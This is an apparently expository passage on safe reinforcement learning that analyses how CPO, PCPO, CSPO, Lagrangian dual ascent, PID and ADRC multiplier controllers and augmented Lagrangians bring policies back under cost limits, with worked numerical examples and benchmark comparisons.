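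Cao and colleagues tested the method on two small problems. In the first, a network had to fit a curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, although parts of the curve went outside that range. With projection, the network followed the curve where it could and levelled off at the boundary without violations. Training with a fixed penalty of weight 1 did not strictly satisfy the constraint. In the second, a controller for a simple moving mass learned to imitate a deliberately bad expert. It moved towards the expert's behaviour but could still bring the mass to its target from all the starting points that the backup could handle, whereas the expert failed from a substantial part of them. Both problems are far smaller than the ant, and neither involves learning from reward. Cao and colleagues name conservatism as the method's main limitation, because the projection can shrink or recombine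 recent updates but can't find a new direction that would be both safe and useful.

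## Bringing a policy back under the limit

A policy can exceed its cost limit before training begins. The limit is zero in both of Yang and colleagues' traffic tasks, so a randomly initialised controller starts infeasible if it ever leaves a light red for too long. Later in training, a noisy estimate or an inaccurate linearisation can push a feasible policy over its limit. The next update then has to lower the cost by at least the excess $b$, but the trust region may not allow such a large change.

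### When no step in the trust region is enough

The step that lowers the surrogate cost most points along $-H^{-1}a$ and goes to the edge of the trust region. It lowers the surrogate cost by

$$\sqrt{2\delta\, a^T H^{-1} a}.$$

If $b$ is larger than this, every policy that meets the linearised limit lies outside the trust region, so CPO's joint problem has no solution.

In the two-parameter example, $a^T H^{-1} a = 2$ and $\delta = 0.025$, so the largest possible reduction is 0.32. What CPO can do depends on the size of the excess:

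- If $b$ is below 0.1, CPO can remove the excess and still raise the surrogate reward.
- At $b = 0.1$, the best step is $(0.05, -0.2)$, which removes the excess and leaves the reward unchanged.
- Between 0.1 and 0.32, CPO can remove the excess only by giving up reward.
- Above 0.32, it can't remove the excess in one update.

Achiam and colleagues' infeasibility test needs the same replacement of $\delta$ with $2\delta$ as their closed form. An implementer who copies the test unchanged would declare the example infeasible from $b = 0.22$ upwards and give up on the joint problem in cases where it has a solution.

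### CPO's recovery step

When the joint problem has no solution, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers cost most:

$$x = -\sqrt{2\delta/s}\; H^{-1} a, \qquad \text{where } s = a^T H^{-1} a.$$

This rule follows naturally from the joint problem. As the excess in the example rises towards 0.32, the set of steps that satisfy both constraints shrinks to a single point, which is the recovery step. CPO's step therefore doesn't jump when it switches from one rule to the other.

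Suppose $b = 0.5$. The recovery step is $(-0.079, -0.158)$. It lowers the surrogate cost by 0.32 and the surrogate reward by 0.47, leaving a cost excess of 0.18. If the gradients stay the same, the joint problem has a solution at the next update. CPO then moves by $(0.018, -0.221)$, which removes the remaining excess and lowers the reward by another 0.15.

A larger violation takes much longer to correct. With $b = 3$ and constant gradients, CPO would take nine recovery steps before the joint problem had a solution again. Each step needs a new batch of experience, collected with a policy that is still over the limit.

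CPO follows the recovery step with a line search, as it does for an ordinary step, but the acceptance test must differ because the recovery step cannot reach the limit even in the linear model. One workable test accepts a step if the surrogate cost falls and the KL divergence stays within $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues describe the recovery step for a single cost. If a policy breaks two limits, the step that reduces one cost fastest may raise the other.

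C-TRPO, which builds the limit into its trust region, needs a similar fallback. Its barrier is defined only for policies whose cost is strictly below the limit, so when the policy is unsafe, C-TRPO minimises cost within an ordinary KL trust region.

### Projecting all the way back

PCPO updates an infeasible policy the same way as a feasible one. It takes a reward step and then projects the result onto the constraint set, however far the policy is from the limit. Yang and colleagues present this as an advantage over CPO, which they expect to recover slowly.

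With $b = 0.5$, the reward step $(0.1, 0.1)$ raises the predicted excess to 0.8. The KL projection then subtracts $0.4 \times (0.5, 1)$, giving a final update of $(-0.1, -0.3)$. This update removes the whole excess in the linear model, but it lowers the surrogate reward by 0.70 and has a KL divergence of 0.065, which is 2.6 times the size of the trust region. The L2 projection also reaches the limit, but it loses more reward and has a larger divergence.

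| Update from $b = 0.5$ | Change in parameters | Change in surrogate reward | Excess left | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, recovery step | (−0.079, −0.158) | −0.47 | 0.18 | 0.025 |
| PCPO, KL projection | (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.70 | 0 | 0.065 |
| PCPO, L2 projection | (−0.22, −0.06) | −0.94 | 0 | 0.099 |
| PCPO, KL projection, shortened to fit the trust region | (−0.062, −0.186) | −0.43 | 0.19 | 0.025 |

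Yang and colleagues write that PCPO lets the agent improve the reward while satisfying the constraint. In the example, this is true only when the excess is below about 0.03. The KL-projected update is the sum of two moves. The shortest move to the limit lowers the reward by 0.75 when $b = 0.5$, and a small move along the limit raises it by 0.05. Only the move along the limit comes from the reward step.

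That trace is still useful. A KL-projected step shortened to fit the trust region lowers the cost almost as much as CPO's recovery step and loses less reward, as the last row of the table shows.

The full projection also relies on the surrogate where it is least accurate. If a step $x$ changes the surrogate cost by $a^T x + 2x^T x$ instead of $a^T x$, as in the earlier line-search example, PCPO's KL projection leaves an excess of 0.20 instead of 0, and the CPO step leaves 0.25 instead of 0.18. If the curvature is 1.5 times as strong, PCPO leaves more excess than CPO, 0.30 compared with 0.28. These figures exclude the error from visiting new states, which also tends to grow with the step.

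When Yang and colleagues trained both methods with a cost limit of zero and a smaller safe area, CPO needed more recovery steps than PCPO to satisfy the constraint. With a limit of zero, any policy with a chance of incurring cost is infeasible, so training is normally in recovery. In their main experiments, they also ran CPO with their small $\delta$ of $10^{-4}$, which makes its recovery step a tenth as long as with Achiam and colleagues' setting. The part of PCPO's correction that removes the existing excess doesn't depend on $\delta$. If these harder zero-limit tasks used the same $\delta$, that setting caused some of CPO's slowness.

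### What PCPO guarantees from an unsafe start

The bound for a feasible policy depends on the new policy staying inside the trust region. Yang and colleagues prove a separate bound for the KL projection from an infeasible policy:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le h + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\left(\delta + \frac{b^2}{2\,a^T H^{-1} a}\right)}.$$

The only new term, the second in the brackets, is the KL divergence of the shortest move from the current policy to the linearised limit. When $b = 0$, the expression reduces to the bound for a feasible start.

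The proof splits the update into two moves. The first projects the reward step onto the set of policies whose surrogate cost is no higher than the current policy's. The current policy belongs to that set, so the argument for a feasible start applies and this move's divergence is at most $\delta$. The second move goes from that projected point to the real limit, and its divergence is the new term in the bound. In the example, the two moves are $(0.025, -0.05)$ and $(-0.125, -0.25)$. Their divergences are 0.0025 and 0.0625, which add up to the 0.065 in the table. The theorem's bound is $0.025 + 0.0625 = 0.0875$.

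The bound loosens as the violation grows because a policy further over the limit needs a longer step to get back, and the surrogate is less reliable over longer steps. For large violations, the square root grows in proportion to $b$. Since $\epsilon_C$ also grows with the length of the step, the permitted excess grows roughly with the square of $b$.

Shrinking the trust region tightens the bound effectively for a feasible policy but does little here. With the settings that allowed an excess of 14 from a feasible start ($\epsilon_C = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.0001$), the bound allows an excess of 350 when $b$ is 0.5 and $a^T H^{-1} a$ is 2, as in the example. A policy that is unsafe at every step has a total of only 100, so the bound excludes no policy.

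The proof also assumes that the violation is small. It replaces the KL divergence of the second move with a quadratic approximation, and drops a cross term between the two moves because $\delta$ is small. The cross term is exactly zero in the two-parameter example, so dropping it adds no error there. The quadratic approximation is a more serious problem because it fails for long moves, and a policy far over the limit needs a long move to get back under it.

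### Correcting part of the violation

Some recent methods are designed to move towards the limit gradually. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) makes the policy safer in increments instead of projecting it directly onto the feasible set. It first solves a surrogate problem without requiring a neural network to represent the solution, which is guaranteed to be closer to the feasible set. It then trains the network to imitate that solution. Mattick and colleagues report that this makes training more stable, especially early on, when the policy has not yet learned where the boundaries are. They also prove that methods of this kind converge to the safe set.

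Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon's *CSPO* introduces Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that acts only while the policy is over the limit.

The correction is based on the shortest move from the current parameters to the linearised limit. This move is

$$\Delta = -\frac{b}{\|a\|^2}\,a,$$

and its length is $b/\|a\|$. In the example with $b = 0.5$, this is $(-0.2, -0.1)$, with a length of 0.22. A steep cost surface, where $\|a\|$ is large, needs only a short move. A flat one needs a long move for the same reduction in cost. CSPO multiplies the move by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that it aims to remove a fraction of the excess. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the target excess is 0.35.

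Instead of applying this move directly, CSPO adds a term to the objective whose gradient produces it. Let $\hat b(\theta)$ be the excess cost that the surrogate predicts for parameters $\theta$. It equals $b$ at the current policy, and its gradient there is $a$. The extra term is

$$q(\theta) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\, w \,\max\big(0, \hat b(\theta)\big)^2, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\|a\|^2 + \varepsilon},$$

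where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm computes $w$ once for each batch and then keeps it fixed. The full objective, which CSPO minimises, is the negative surrogate reward plus $\lambda \hat b(\theta)$ plus $q(\theta)$. At the current policy its gradient is

$$-g + \lambda a + \alpha w \max(0, b)\, a = -g + \lambda_{\text{eff}}\, a,$$

which gives the effective multiplier

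$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha \max(0, b)}{\|a\|^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

Dual ascent still changes the ordinary multiplier $\lambda$ slowly. The second part takes effect as soon as the policy breaks the limit and returns to zero as soon as the policy is feasible again. Since $q$ and its gradient are zero for every feasible policy, adding $q$ doesn't change which policies satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum.

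### How much the extra term does

In the example, a plain gradient step lowers the cost only if the effective multiplier is above $g^T a/\|a\|^2 = 9/5 = 1.8$. Suppose $\lambda$ has reached 1.75 and $b$ is 0.5. An ordinary Lagrangian method would still raise the cost. With $\alpha = 0.85$, CSPO adds 0.085, so the effective multiplier is 1.835 and the cost starts to fall. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it adds only 0.03, which leaves the multiplier below 1.8.

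The correction helps much less when $\lambda$ is far too low. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the extra term outweighs the reward gradient only when the excess is above 10.6. Belouadah and colleagues prove more generally that, for small enough gradient steps, the violation must fall once it exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\alpha$. Their proof doesn't rule out the violation continuing to grow below that threshold.

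The fraction $\alpha$ therefore sets how strongly the algorithm corrects, not the share of the excess that each batch removes. The gradient of $q$ gives the intended move only with a step length of 1 and no competing reward gradient, whereas the experiments used a learning rate of 0.0003. Measuring cost in different units doesn't alter the correction, because $b$ and $a$ change together. But multiplying all rewards by ten weakens the correction relative to the reward gradient, so an $\alpha$ that works well for one reward scale may be too small for another.

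In practice, CSPO builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a first-order method related to TRPO. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, here 20%. CSPO takes many small gradient steps on each batch and stops early if the KL divergence exceeds 0.02. It doesn't use conjugate gradients, but it needs one more gradient calculation per batch than a standard Lagrangian version of PPO.

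The weight $w$ depends on a noisy gradient, so Belouadah and colleagues restrict it to a fixed range and smooth it across batches. Their detailed pseudocode for $w$ leaves the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ out of the cost gradient, although the objective includes it. With their $\gamma$ of 0.99, this makes $w$ 10,000 times larger before the restriction applies. Implementers will therefore need a different range for the formula in the main text than for the pseudocode.

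### How quickly CSPO recovers

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Five of the tasks reward a walking or swimming robot for moving forwards and penalise excessive speed. In the other four, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons without entering unsafe regions. They trained each method five times, for 500 epochs of 20,000 time steps each, and set $\alpha$ to 0.85 for the speed tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks.

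They measured recovery in three ways:

- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation is the return at the end of the violation divided by the return at its start.
- Violation frequency is the share of epochs over the limit, leaving out the first 30% of training.

The detailed results report the number of violations rather than their frequency. Each violation counted must be a single epoch, because 112 separate violations lasting 7 epochs each would not fit into a 500-epoch run. The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lag, which adds an ordinary adaptive multiplier to PPO, and with APPO, which also adds a quadratic penalty.

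| Task | Time to safety: CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lag | Epochs over the limit: CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 66 | 116 | 112 |
| PointButton | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 104 | 145 | 83 |
| CarGoal | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 117 | 135 | 141 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 116 | 142 | 214 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 123 | 139 | 122 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 101 | 135 | 140 |
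| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 | 40 | 84 | 110 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 13 | 129 | 83 |
| Swimmer | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 20 | 25 | 28 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lag in every task. When FOCOPS, CUP, APPO and the PID method of Stooke and colleagues are also compared, CSPO had the shortest time to safety in six tasks and APPO had the shortest in the other three. CSPO also had the fewest epochs over the limit in five tasks. APPO's penalty starts to act shortly before the policy reaches the limit, whereas CSPO's starts only after the policy has crossed it.

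A method can have a short average time to safety and still spend as long over the limit, if it exceeds the limit more often. For the ant, CSPO and PPO-Lag spent almost the same number of epochs in violation. Dividing those totals by each method's average time to safety suggests about 24 short violations with CSPO and 9 long ones with PPO-Lag. When a policy's cost stays close to the limit, sampling noise alone also produces many brief violations, which lower the average. None of the three measures records how far the cost exceeded the limit.

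The methods differ even less in reward preservation. CSPO's values were between 1.00 and 1.01 in seven tasks, 0.96 in PointButton and 0.91 in Swimmer, where they varied greatly between runs. Most of the other methods also scored close to 1. Slower recoveries tend to score higher because the return usually rises during training. For example, FOCOPS scored 1.03 for the ant but took 24 epochs to recover. The ratio is also hard to interpret in CarButton, where final returns were close to zero and sometimes negative.

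Belouadah and colleagues report that CSPO's final policies had the highest return among methods within the limit on most of the tasks, including all four navigation tasks. HalfCheetah was a clear exception, where CSPO reached a return of 2,008 and FOCOPS, also within the limit, reached 2,871.

The results give some support to scaling the correction by the steepness of the cost surface. In the three tasks where APPO was faster, Belouadah and colleagues compared violations in the flattest 30% of cases with those in the steepest 30%. For the ant, CSPO took 3.6 epochs to recover on flat surfaces and 5.3 on steep ones. For the humanoid, it took 2.3 and 6.2. They interpret the slower recovery as intended, because a strong correction could overshoot on steep surfaces. But violations on steep surfaces may also have been larger to begin with. Comparing CSPO with a version that fixes $w$ at 1 would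 test the scaling more directly than comparing it with APPO, which differs in other ways too.

Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that CSPO depends on accurate cost gradients, which are hard to estimate when costs are rare or change abruptly. A cost surface can look flat because a batch contains few unsafe steps, and CSPO then applies a strong correction in a direction that is mostly noise. They also acknowledge that the best $\alpha$ depends on the task. Instead of tuning it, they tried setting $\alpha$ to the excess cost divided by the limit, capped at 1, so a cost of 30 with a limit of 25 gives 0.2. This controlled violations about as well as the fixed values but didn't consistently improve the reward.

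The recovery measurements cover only methods that carry a multiplier from one update to the next. They don't include CPO or PCPO, so they can't show whether CSPO's partial corrections bring a policy back under the limit faster than a recovery step or a full projection.

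## Training with a Lagrangian penalty instead

At every update, CPO and PCPO work out afresh how strongly cost should count. A Lagrangian method instead keeps a running guess and revises it after every policy update:

1. Update the policy to increase the penalised objective $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - h)$.
2. Run the new policy and measure its excess cost $b$.
3. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \beta b)$.

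Here $\beta$ is the multiplier's learning rate, not C-TRPO's barrier weight. The $\max$ keeps $\lambda$ from becoming negative, because a negative $\lambda$ would reward the agent for incurring cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the limit.

The first step needs very little new code. PPO and TRPO implementations already compute an advantage for every recorded action, and the penalised version replaces it with $A_R - \lambda A_C$. Stooke and colleagues train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost. Earlier implementations trained one network on the combined signal, so its predictions went out of date whenever $\lambda$ changed.

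### Why only the final policy has to be safe

The penalised objective is the Lagrangian, $L(\pi, \lambda)$. Training looks for a saddle point, where the policy maximises $L$ for the given multiplier and the multiplier minimises $L$ for the given policy. For a policy that breaks the limit, $L$ falls without bound as $\lambda$ grows, while the minimum of $L$ over $\lambda$ for a feasible policy is its reward. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the feasible policy with the highest reward.

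Lagrangian methods solve the problem in the opposite order, looking for the multiplier whose best policy has the lowest $L$. For some problems the two orders give different answers. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that the two orders agree in constrained reinforcement learning. They agree in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action with a limit of 0.5, where $L = p(1-\lambda) + 0.5\lambda$. The maximum of $L$ over $p$ is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 0.5, which is also the reward of the best feasible policy.

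Even at $\lambda = 1$, though, every $p$ scores the same, as with a fixed penalty. A learner that fully optimised its policy after each change of $\lambda$ would jump between always and never taking the risky action, and only the average of its policies over training would be correct. Some recent variants address this by regularising the multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions one, C-PG, which has a proof that the last policy converges, not just the average.

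Under the update rule, the multiplier stops changing only if $b = 0$, or if $\lambda = 0$ and the policy has slack, so a converged policy respects the limit. This reasoning does not apply to policies before convergence. Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so training may produce many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

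### CPO's multiplier and the accumulated one

When TRPO is the optimiser underneath, the penalised step is

$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{v^T H^{-1} v}}\; H^{-1} v, \qquad v = g - \lambda a.$$

Several of the updates in the previous sections are special cases of the penalised step. In the two-parameter example, $\lambda = 0$ gives the plain reward step and $\lambda = 4/3$ gives CPO's step, $(0.1, -0.1)$. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, the penalised step approaches CPO's recovery step. With $\lambda = 1$, it has the same direction as the KL projection's step but is longer, because the penalised step always goes to the edge of the trust region. It is $(0.112, 0)$ instead of $(0.05, 0)$ and ends 0.12 over the limit.

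CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO can produce the same policy updates, but they set $\lambda$ differently. Under dual ascent, $\lambda$ is its starting value plus $\beta$ times the sum of all past excesses, as long as it hasn't been cut off at zero. Computing this sum doesn't require the separate cost gradient or the second conjugate-gradient solution that CPO needs. The sum also averages out noise. With $\beta = 0.01$, an error of 3.7 in one cost measurement changes $\lambda$ by only 0.037. But $\lambda$ is set without predicting how the next step will change the cost.

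### Lag and overshoot

Suppose the gradients in the example stay the same between updates, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and $\beta = 1$. The policy begins with a slack of 0.1.

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier used | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.46 | 2.25 | 2.78 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.05 |
| Excess afterwards | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.23 | −0.07 | −0.86 | −0.06 |

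The penalised step lowers the cost only if $\lambda$ is above $g^T H^{-1} a / a^T H^{-1} a = 1.5$. The multiplier reaches this value only by adding up violations, so it lags and the excess keeps growing for four updates.

Once $\lambda$ passes 1.5, the cost falls, but the policy is still over the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising. It peaks at 3.01, about twice the 1.5 needed, in the update that brings the policy back under the limit. The policy then becomes far too cautious, and the slack grows to 0.86 before the multiplier falls back to 1.5. After 13 updates, the cycle starts again almost exactly where it began.

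The surrogate reward rises by 1.08 over that cycle. Holding the multiplier at 1.5 would have kept the cost constant and raised the reward by 2.06, so in this example the oscillation roughly halves the reward gain and produces six unsafe policies.

The overshoot can get worse if a program sets $\lambda$ after the policy update but uses the cost measured before it, because the multiplier is then always one batch behind. In the example, this raises the peak excess from 0.79 to 1.07.

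Stooke and colleagues explain the pattern with a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. If the policy and the multiplier both follow their gradients continuously, the parameters obey

$$\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + \beta\, b\, a = 0.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and $A$, the curvature of the penalised objective, acts as friction. With constant gradients there is no curvature, so nothing damps the oscillation. Real objectives have curvature, but it may be too weak to damp the oscillation enough, and where it has the wrong sign it amplifies the oscillation.

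Control engineers call a rule that adds up past errors an integral controller. When one is badly tuned, its output trails the error by a quarter of a cycle. The table shows this lag, with the multiplier peaking as the excess passes through zero. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag in DoggoButton1, a task in which a four-legged robot with 12 joints must press buttons. They saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

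### Starting value, learning rate and scale

In the example, starting the multiplier at 1.5 avoids most of the trouble, keeping the excess at about 0.1 or less. But a good starting value depends on $g$, $a$ and $H$, which change as the policy learns. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large starting value or learning rate may lead to low reward, and that small ones may lead to constraint violations.

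Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to show how much the right value varies. They did ten runs each in four navigation tasks and, in an extended version of the study, four speed-limited walking tasks. The multiplier at which the average cost crossed a limit of 25 was different in every task. Dual ascent matched the best fixed multiplier in the Circle and Goal tasks and did better in Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute the better results to its very different path through training.

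A higher learning rate can reduce the excess, but it can also make the multiplier swing sharply or lower the return. In the example, $\beta = 0.1$ lets the excess reach 2.60. With $\beta = 10$, the excess stays at or below 0.23 for the first dozen updates, but the multiplier jumps from 1.33 to 3.63 in a single update and is back at 0 two updates later. Stooke and colleagues observed a similar trade-off in DoggoGoal2, where the robot walks to a target past hazards. Higher learning rates made the cost swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the return also fell. In DoggoButton1, at a rate of 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes, so the agent was often learning only from reward or only from cost.

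The scale of the reward matters just as much. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best feasible policy unchanged but raises the break-even multiplier in the example from 1.5 to 15. The excess then follows the same path with $\beta = 1$ as it did with $\beta = 0.1$ before the change. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by multiplying the cost gradient by $\|g\|/\|a\|$, the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. A multiplier of 1 then gives reward and cost equal influence, which makes it a natural starting value. When they scaled the rewards in PointGoal1 by 0.1, 1 and 10, the learning curves were nearly identical with the ratio and very different without it. Errors in the estimate of $a$ make the ratio less accurate, so Spoor and colleagues smooth it across batches.

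A large multiplier can also make plain gradient steps too long, because the length of $g - \lambda a$ increases as $\lambda$ grows. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by $1 + \lambda$, so that $\lambda = 3$ gives reward a weight of 0.25 and cost 0.75. TRPO doesn't need this correction because it rescales every step to the edge of the trust region.

### Proportional and derivative terms

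The standard engineering remedy for a sluggish integral controller is a PID controller, which also responds to the current error (the proportional term) and to its rate of change (the derivative term). In the version by Stooke and colleagues, the multiplier is

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\, b + K_I I + K_D \max(0, \Delta J_C)\big).$$

$I$ is the running sum of excesses, cut off at zero, and $\Delta J_C$ is the change in cost since the last update. With $K_P = K_D = 0$ the rule reduces to dual ascent with $\beta = K_I$.

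The proportional term adds $K_P\, a a^T$ to the friction matrix $A$, so it damps movement that changes the cost but not movement along the limit. With $K_I = K_P = 1$ in the example, the excess peaks at 0.66 instead of 0.79 and the slack at 0.24 instead of 0.86. From the tenth update on, the policy stays within 0.05 of the limit.

The derivative term can respond before any violation. Suppose that a policy's cost is 0.4 below the limit and one update raises it by 0.3. The multiplier from dual ascent is still 0, but the derivative term with $K_D = 1$ contributes 0.3. The term ignores falling costs, so it doesn't slow down a recovery. Its weakness is noise, because it responds to chance rises in measured cost as well as real ones. Stooke and colleagues smooth both new terms.

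They tested the method on PPO. In DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, adding a $K_P$ of 0.25 or 1 reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for any $K_I$ above $10^{-4}$, and returns stayed fairly high for any $K_I$ below $10^{-1}$. A proportional term also lowered the sum of positive violations over a whole training run in all four tasks they examined, with robots ranging from a simple point to the four-legged one, except at the highest integral gains. In DoggoButton1, a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Each setting had only four runs, but the improvement holds across several orders of magnitude of $K_I$.

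Later groups had less success with PID control. In *Saute RL* (2022), it performed about the same as ordinary dual ascent on TRPO, even after significant tuning. On the Car Goal task, PID had a slightly lower average cost, 13.7 compared with 16.7, but one episode in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more, compared with 64 for dual ascent. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID with several cost limits at once and found that it tracked them stably only in a narrow range of settings, such as $K_I = 10^{-3}$. This may be because each limit has its own multiplier, and changing the policy in response to one multiplier also changes the other costs.

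Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains instead of solving it. The extended version of their study compared dual ascent, PID control and the best fixed multiplier. No method was consistently best, and the ranking changed with the cost limit even within a task. In PointGoal1, none of them kept the average cost at or below 25. But the extended study used only one PID setting, with $K_P = K_I = 10^{-4}$ and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues had used a $K_P$ of 0.1, a thousand times as high, for the same task and with the same scaling of the gradients. At $10^{-4}$, the proportional term adds only 0.0025 to the multiplier when the cost exceeds its limit by 25, so the comparison barely tests proportional damping, though it does show how easily a practitioner can choose gains that give no benefit.

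Spoor and colleagues also found large differences between runs. A method that met the limit on average could still produce individual policies that broke it. They ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

### A moving target and a disturbance estimate

Zhang and colleagues' ADRC method takes its name from active disturbance rejection control, a technique that estimates everything the controller can't model and compensates for it. The method changes the multiplier update in two ways.

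First, the multiplier no longer responds to the distance from the limit but to the distance from a target that starts at the policy's initial cost and moves smoothly to the limit. If the cost starts at 75 and isn't yet changing, the limit is 25 and the speed setting $c$ is 0.1, the target after $t$ updates is

$$y(t) = 25 + 50\,(1 + 0.1t)\,e^{-0.1t}.$$

It is 62 after 10 updates and 27 after 50, so a policy that starts far over the limit doesn't build up a huge multiplier in the first few batches. But the method allows early violations by design, so it suits training in a simulator.

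Second, an observer estimates the disturbance, meaning whatever moves the cost apart from the multiplier. This includes noise and the pull of reward learning. Combining the two parts gives

$$\lambda = (k_1 + \omega k_2)\,e + (k_2 + \omega)\,\dot e + \omega k_1 \int e \; dt - \ddot y,$$

where $e = J_C - y$ is the distance from the target, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are gains that the user sets, and $\omega$ determines how quickly the observer adapts. Implementers should start from this final rule. The model and observer equations printed before it have a higher multiplier pushing the cost up, and the rule follows from them only after reversing that sign.

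Written this way, the rule is a PID controller on $e$. Zhang and colleagues present PID control as a special case of their method, but when $\omega$ is fixed and the target is constant, a PID rule with suitable gains can do everything the observer does. In practice, the new parts are the moving target and the automatic choice of $\omega$, which the algorithm recalculates from the measured costs. That calculation takes the largest ratio between changes in the cost's acceleration and changes in the cost itself, so a noisy batch in which the cost barely changes can inflate the result.

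Zhang and colleagues measured how often policies exceeded the limit during training with four optimisers: PPO, TRPO, DDPG and TD3. Only DDPG and TD3 reuse data from older policies.

| Share of training in violation (%) | CarPush: dual ascent | PID | ADRC | RacecarGoal: dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
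| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

With PPO and TRPO, ADRC had about a third fewer violations than PID. With DDPG and TD3, the results depended on the task, with little difference in RacecarGoal. Results varied widely between runs. For PPO in RacecarGoal, the standard deviation was 22 percentage points with ADRC and 25 with PID. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 74%, is a best case. Even in the table's best result, the policy violated the constraint for 29% of its training.

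In an ablation with PPO on RacecarGoal, the full method violated the constraint for 33% of training. Removing the moving target raised this to 65%, and removing the observer gain raised it to 54%. The PID baseline was in violation for 79% of training. The version without the moving target is a PID rule with automatically chosen gains, so it probably beat the baseline because its gains were better, not because it used a different kind of control.

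Tuning still matters. Every setting Zhang and colleagues tried beat PID and dual ascent in this task, but raising $k_1$ from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

The safer behaviour can carry over to the final policy. In the Swimmer task with PPO, ADRC cut the final violation rate from 28% to 14% with almost the same reward (29.4 compared with 30.1). Its average cost was also lower, 16.8 instead of 22.4, so part of the improvement comes from staying further below the limit. With TRPO, ADRC had fewer violations and a higher reward.

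### Adding a quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, changes the policy's objective as well as the multiplier update. For a single cost limit the objective is

$$J_R(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,\hat b(\pi)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big],$$

where $\hat b(\pi)$ is the predicted excess cost of the new policy and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. Its gradient is $g - \max(0, \lambda + \rho \hat b)\,a$, so at the start of an update it acts like a proportional term with $K_P = \rho$. As the policy changes within the update, however, $\hat b$ changes with it. The penalty can therefore take effect in the same update that would break the limit, while a PID rule has to wait for the next measurement.

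In the example, suppose that $\lambda = 0$ and $\rho = 10$, and that the algorithm maximises this objective exactly within the trust region. The effective multiplier in the first update is then 1.07, and the policy ends 0.11 over the limit instead of 0.20. As $\rho$ increases, the step approaches CPO's. The augmented Lagrangian lies between the two approaches because it combines a multiplier carried over from earlier updates with a correction based on a prediction.

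The quadratic term adds the same damping, $\rho\, a a^T$, but also a term proportional to the excess times the curvature of the cost, which can counteract the damping where it is negative. Stooke and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring PID control.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, apply the method to policies that start from a random action and refine it in many small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the action. When reward and cost are learned estimates, the Lagrangian is a rough function of the action, and its shape changes with $\lambda$. The quadratic term makes it smoother near the limit. Cheng and colleagues report competitive returns with fewer violations. Their claim that the term leaves the probabilities of all actions unchanged at the optimal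 multiplier is too strong. With $\lambda = \rho = 1$, the term raises the penalty on an action predicted to exceed the limit by 1 from 1 to 1.5, which makes that action less likely.

### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier penalises cost equally in every state. If the agent must stay safe from every starting state, and not just on average, one weight will be too high for harmless states and too low for dangerous ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALaM, a method that trains a neural network to output a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state $s$.

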